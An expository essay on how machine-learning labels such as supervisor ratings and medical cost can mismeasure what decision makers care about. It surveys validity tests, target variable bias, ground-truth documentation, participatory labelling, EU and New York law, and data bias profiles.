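Checking who shares an office with their supervisor could explain a gap between groups. Suppose that among employees with equal sales, supervisors give good ratings to 60% of those who share their office and 30% of those who work elsewhere. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 share an office with their supervisor, 54% of group 1 and 36% of group 2 get good ratings. Sales are equal and no supervisor treats the groups differently, but there is an 18-point gap because the ratings partly measure how often a supervisor sees someone.

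Convergent validity is easy to overestimate, because agreement with another measure supports the label only if that measure is also sound. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores that also treat arrests as crimes. Ratings would similarly agree with promotions if the same supervisors decided both. In another of their examples, a statistical model gave a low score to Sarah Wysocki, a teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. The principal's opinion is evidence against the model, but a company can't assume its own supervisors are equally good judges.

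The tests also apply to labels that software produces. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models that judge the quality of text.

Medical cost would probably pass for face validity, since sicker patients generally cost more to treat. It fails for predictive validity, because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. A developer with access to patients' diagnoses and laboratory results could have discovered this cheaply before any hospital used the software, since the data already existed.

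However, Jacobs and Wallach applied their tests to cases whose harms were already known, so their work doesn't show that developers would have run the right test or acted on the result. They also stress that validity is a matter of degree. Without a fixed threshold, a company that wants to keep its label can call weak evidence good enough. The best example of a test prompting action is still the hospital study, in which outside researchers checked the label and the software's manufacturer then helped to test a new one in an experiment.

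### When an accurate label still misleads

A label can record exactly what happened and still be the wrong thing to predict. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) identify five sources of "target variable bias", their term for systematic differences between the outcome decision makers care about and the label they have. For example, a hospital may want to know which patients will have a medical crisis if they don't get extra care, but train its model on past emergency stays.

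| Source | How it could arise at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The records miss patients who went to another hospital |
| Intervention effects | Extra care prevented crises, so the patients who got it look low-risk |
| Selective labels | Nobody knows how patients who got extra care would have fared without it |
| Selection bias | Doctors enrolled patients from one group more often, so outcomes without extra care are scarcer for that group |
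| Confounding | Doctors enrolled patients who seemed motivated, and motivation also improves health, but nobody recorded it |

Effective treatment can reverse a risk ranking. Suppose 60% of the sickest patients would have a crisis without extra care and 20% would with it. If all of them received it, the records show a crisis rate of 20% for them and, say, 30% for moderately ill patients who received no extra care. A model trained on these records ranks the moderately ill patients as higher risk, and the hospital may stop giving extra care to the patients who benefited most. Checking the records for mistakes would not reveal the problem, because every entry is correct.

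Of the five sources, only measurement error can occur when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. For example, removing a comment doesn't change whether it was toxic. The other four sources matter in lending, hiring, bail and medicine, where a decision changes what happens to someone or determines whether anyone finds out.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks, including tests of validity, sensitivity analysis, experiments with artificial errors and outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a model to predict one proxy and see how well it predicts others. For example, a child welfare agency may record whether investigators confirmed abuse, whether anyone reported the family again and whether the child went into foster care or to hospital. If a model trained on foster care placements also predicts hospital visits, both may reflect danger to the child. Predicting only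 new reports would be weaker evidence, because closely watched families may have more reports as well as more placements.

The check that takes the least work is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. Developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. With a perfect prediction of medical cost, a hospital would still give priority to a White patient over an equally ill Black patient whose care costs less. Developers could find this problem in a meeting if someone there knew that equally ill patients had different costs, but they would miss it if they all believed that cost tracked need.

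There is little evidence about how these problems affect the people who use predictions. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a model and found that only a small fraction had examined anything related to target variable bias.

### Recording how people made the label

Developers should at least name the transcription convention beside every score. Switching from verbatim to clean references sharply raised the error rate of one of Rev's speech recognizers, so a customer who saw the two rates without the conventions could easily think they came from different products.

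In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) ask for much fuller records. They argue that every ground truth is a human construction, because people choose what to observe, which categories to allow and who assigns them. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. The researchers then merged the types into five and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Part of such an improvement is automatic, because confusing two merged types no longer counts as an error. Which set of types is better depends on the use, so mission planners choosing a landing site would have to decide whether five are enough.

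Choices about labels can become invisible to people who use the data. A popular dataset for testing algorithms labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its source also had a category for mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the dataset's creator cautiously merged with the poisonous ones. Nobody can now tell from the data which mushrooms those were. If a model correctly identified one of them as edible, the benchmark would count that as a mistake.

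Högberg and colleagues want dataset creators to describe the choices they made, how other choices could have changed the results, and the conditions under which others can use the data. For the invented hiring label, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Supervisor ratings |
|---|---|
| Intended construct | Job performance in the first year, including teamwork |
| Who assigned the label | 20 supervisors, each rating their own staff |
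| Instructions | Compare each employee with others in the same role |
| Allowed values | 1 to 5, with 1, 2 and 3 later merged into "not good" |
| Disagreements | None on record, because each employee has one rating |
| People without a label | Rejected applicants and recruits who left within a year |
| Alternatives | Sales and customer reviews |
| Known weaknesses | Supervisors rarely see employees who work elsewhere |

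Some ground truths are better than others, even if all of them are constructed. People designed both the billing system and the blood test, but the blood test is a better measure of kidney disease. Högberg and colleagues say that a ground truth can be reliable within a particular context, and they call this "situated reliability".

A more serious doubt is that records like this might not have prevented known harms. Medical cost was already known to be the usual label in the industry, so a form that recorded only the label's name would have changed nothing. The useful entries would have been the intended construct and the known weaknesses, because a developer would have had to write "need for care" beside "cost" and think about who might need care without getting it.

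Records also describe the rules better than they describe what people did. In Mishra and Gorana's Indian audit, transcribers corrected the students' grammar despite instructions not to. An accurate copy of those instructions would have made the transcripts look more trustworthy than they were.

Filling in a form takes little work, but Högberg and colleagues also want developers to create several ground truths for the same task and compare the results. They accept that this is more expensive, and argue that developers should weigh the expense against the harm of overestimating how well a system works. Their argument rests on examples of unrecorded choices, which show why better records are needed but not that developers who read such records choose different labels.

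### Asking the people affected

Employees may know things about ratings that the company's data don't contain, such as which supervisors never watch the people they rate. Högberg and colleagues recommend that developers construct ground truths with experts in the field. That is sensible, but a hospital could follow this recommendation by consulting only doctors and no patients.

Taking part in labelling also gives people little influence over the label. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a large collection of pictures for training image recognition. They confirmed whether a picture showed a given concept, and the creators kept pictures on which enough workers agreed. Their task did not include judging whether the concept itself made sense. There can also be too few labellers. OpenAI used the judgments of 40 contractors to adjust GPT-3, an early language model,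 and its researchers warned that this group was "clearly not representative" of everyone its models would affect.

Mei and colleagues provide a better model because they surveyed six people with aphasia about what a transcript should contain. The participants preferred heavily cleaned text, which might have surprised an outsider, although some also saw a use for lighter cleaning.

A transcription service can resolve that disagreement by offering both styles, but a care programme with one list of places can't. Suppose a hospital asks ten patients which label it should use. Six have several stable conditions and want it to count conditions, while four have one uncontrolled condition and want it to predict emergency visits. If the majority decides, the four have no influence. If the hospital weights the two labels 0.6 and 0.4, everyone has some influence, but a place may go to someone who ranks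 first on neither label. Doctors could instead decide after hearing from the patients, and publish their reasons.

The hospital should announce how it will turn answers into a label before it collects them. Otherwise it can pick a method after seeing the answers, choosing the one that produces the label it already wanted. Letting participants design the voting body doesn't avoid this problem. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study of toxicity juries had different priorities, so a company would still have had to decide whose jury to use.

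Involving patients might well have exposed the problem with using medical cost as the label. A patient who had missed appointments for lack of transport could have told developers that low spending doesn't mean good health. But the developers would have had to ask about spending in particular, and one patient's experience would not have shown how common the problem was. Talking to a few dozen patients costs far less than examining thousands, so interviews are a good way to learn which weaknesses to test for. Neither the aphasia survey nor the jury study shows that a developer changed a product's label because of what participants said.

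### What European and New York law require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring developers to name the construct. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. Developers of these systems must have suitable practices for labelling data and for formulating assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

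These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that year (official text on EUR-Lex). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the clause on assumptions. A company that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool with a poor label could stay in use for years.

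The amendment also broadens a permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission now covers employers that use a high-risk system as well as the system's developers, under strict conditions. This could help a company find out whether supervisors rate ethnic groups differently, but the amendment doesn't require employers to check.

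A developer could comply with the clause on assumptions by writing that supervisor ratings measure job performance. Article 10 does not prescribe a test of that statement. Technical standards could specify what evidence would be enough, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The documentation is meant for regulators and the bodies that assess products, so a rejected applicant may never see what the developer assumed.

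New York City's Local Law 144 takes the opposite approach. Employers may use software to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor reports how often the software selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the software produces scores, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

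Suppose 120 of 200 applicants in group 1 and 80 of 200 in group 2 score above the median. The scoring rates are 60% and 40%, so group 2's impact ratio is 0.67. The auditor can calculate these figures without knowing what the software predicts. If the company later discovered that all its supervisor ratings were wrong, the published figures would still be correct.

The New York law produces numbers that applicants can read, while the European law requires a statement about the data, which a regulator can question. Selection rates alone would have made White patients at the hospital seem disadvantaged. A regulator who read "we assume that medical cost measures the need for care" would have had a better reason to ask for evidence, but might not have asked. It is too early for studies to show whether the European rules change which labels developers choose.

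### Data bias profiles

Article 10 tells developers to look for bias but not how to measure it. In 2025 *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposed a "data bias profile", a few numbers that a developer could publish with a dataset. The researchers first tested which kinds of bias do the most damage. They took seven datasets and either removed training records from the disadvantaged group or changed some of its positive labels to negative. They then measured the gap in true positive rates on test data they had not altered. Four of their results, in percentage points, show how much the effects varied:

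| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Employment, people who are not White | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

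In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as removing every woman. The test data were "unbiased" only in that the researchers had not altered them, so the label in COMPAS, for instance, was still rearrest.

The differences between datasets depend largely on proxies, meaning features that reveal a person's group. In the income and X-ray data, a model could nearly always tell women from men by the other features, so it could learn to give women lower scores. In the employment data, where a model was much worse at identifying a person's group, the wrong labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups, and the gap between them grew less than in the other two datasets. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that the wrong labels were harmless.

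The paper also suggests that when even a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data may be better than including it. Six of the eight comparisons support this. But in five of those six, the difference is no larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, so the finding needs more evidence before anyone acts on it.

The profile has one number for each kind of bias: the difference in size between the groups, how well the other features predict a person's group, and the "separation difference", which is meant to detect label bias. To calculate the last one, the developer trains a model on the recorded labels and measures how well it separates positive cases from negative ones. The idea is that wrong labels make a group's cases harder to separate. With A for the advantaged group and D for the disadvantaged one:

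separation difference = ½ × [(AUC of A's positives against D's negatives − AUC of D's positives against A's negatives) + (AUC within A − AUC within D)]

Each AUC is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. If the four values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.75, the separation difference is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15. In the experiments, the difference rose as the researchers changed more labels, though the increase was barely noticeable in COMPAS.

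The method is easy to apply because it needs no second label, but without one it can't separate the effect of a wrong label from a real difference between groups. The researchers acknowledge that separating them may be impossible, and they set no threshold for when a value is too high. For example, the profile for the income data indicates considerable label bias by marital status. The survey may have recorded unmarried people's incomes less accurately, or their incomes may be harder to predict.

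A test based on the separation difference could also miss the problem with a label like medical cost. If poor access to care keeps a patient's spending low year after year, past spending predicts future spending well. A model might then separate high-cost from low-cost patients equally well in both groups, and the difference would be close to zero.

In the paper's demonstration, the profile helped with a different decision, whether to remove proxies. It showed strong proxies for marital status in the income data, and removing the strongest one greatly reduced the gaps between groups. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, removing one made little difference. The paper still measured these gaps against the recorded labels, and it used standard research datasets instead of a developer's product.

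The researchers' advice to practitioners is more likely to catch a problem like the hospital's. They recommend finding several possible labels and choosing among them with help from experts in the field. A developer of care management software who followed this advice could have trained a second model with chronic conditions as the label, and would then have had to explain why the two models chose such different patients.
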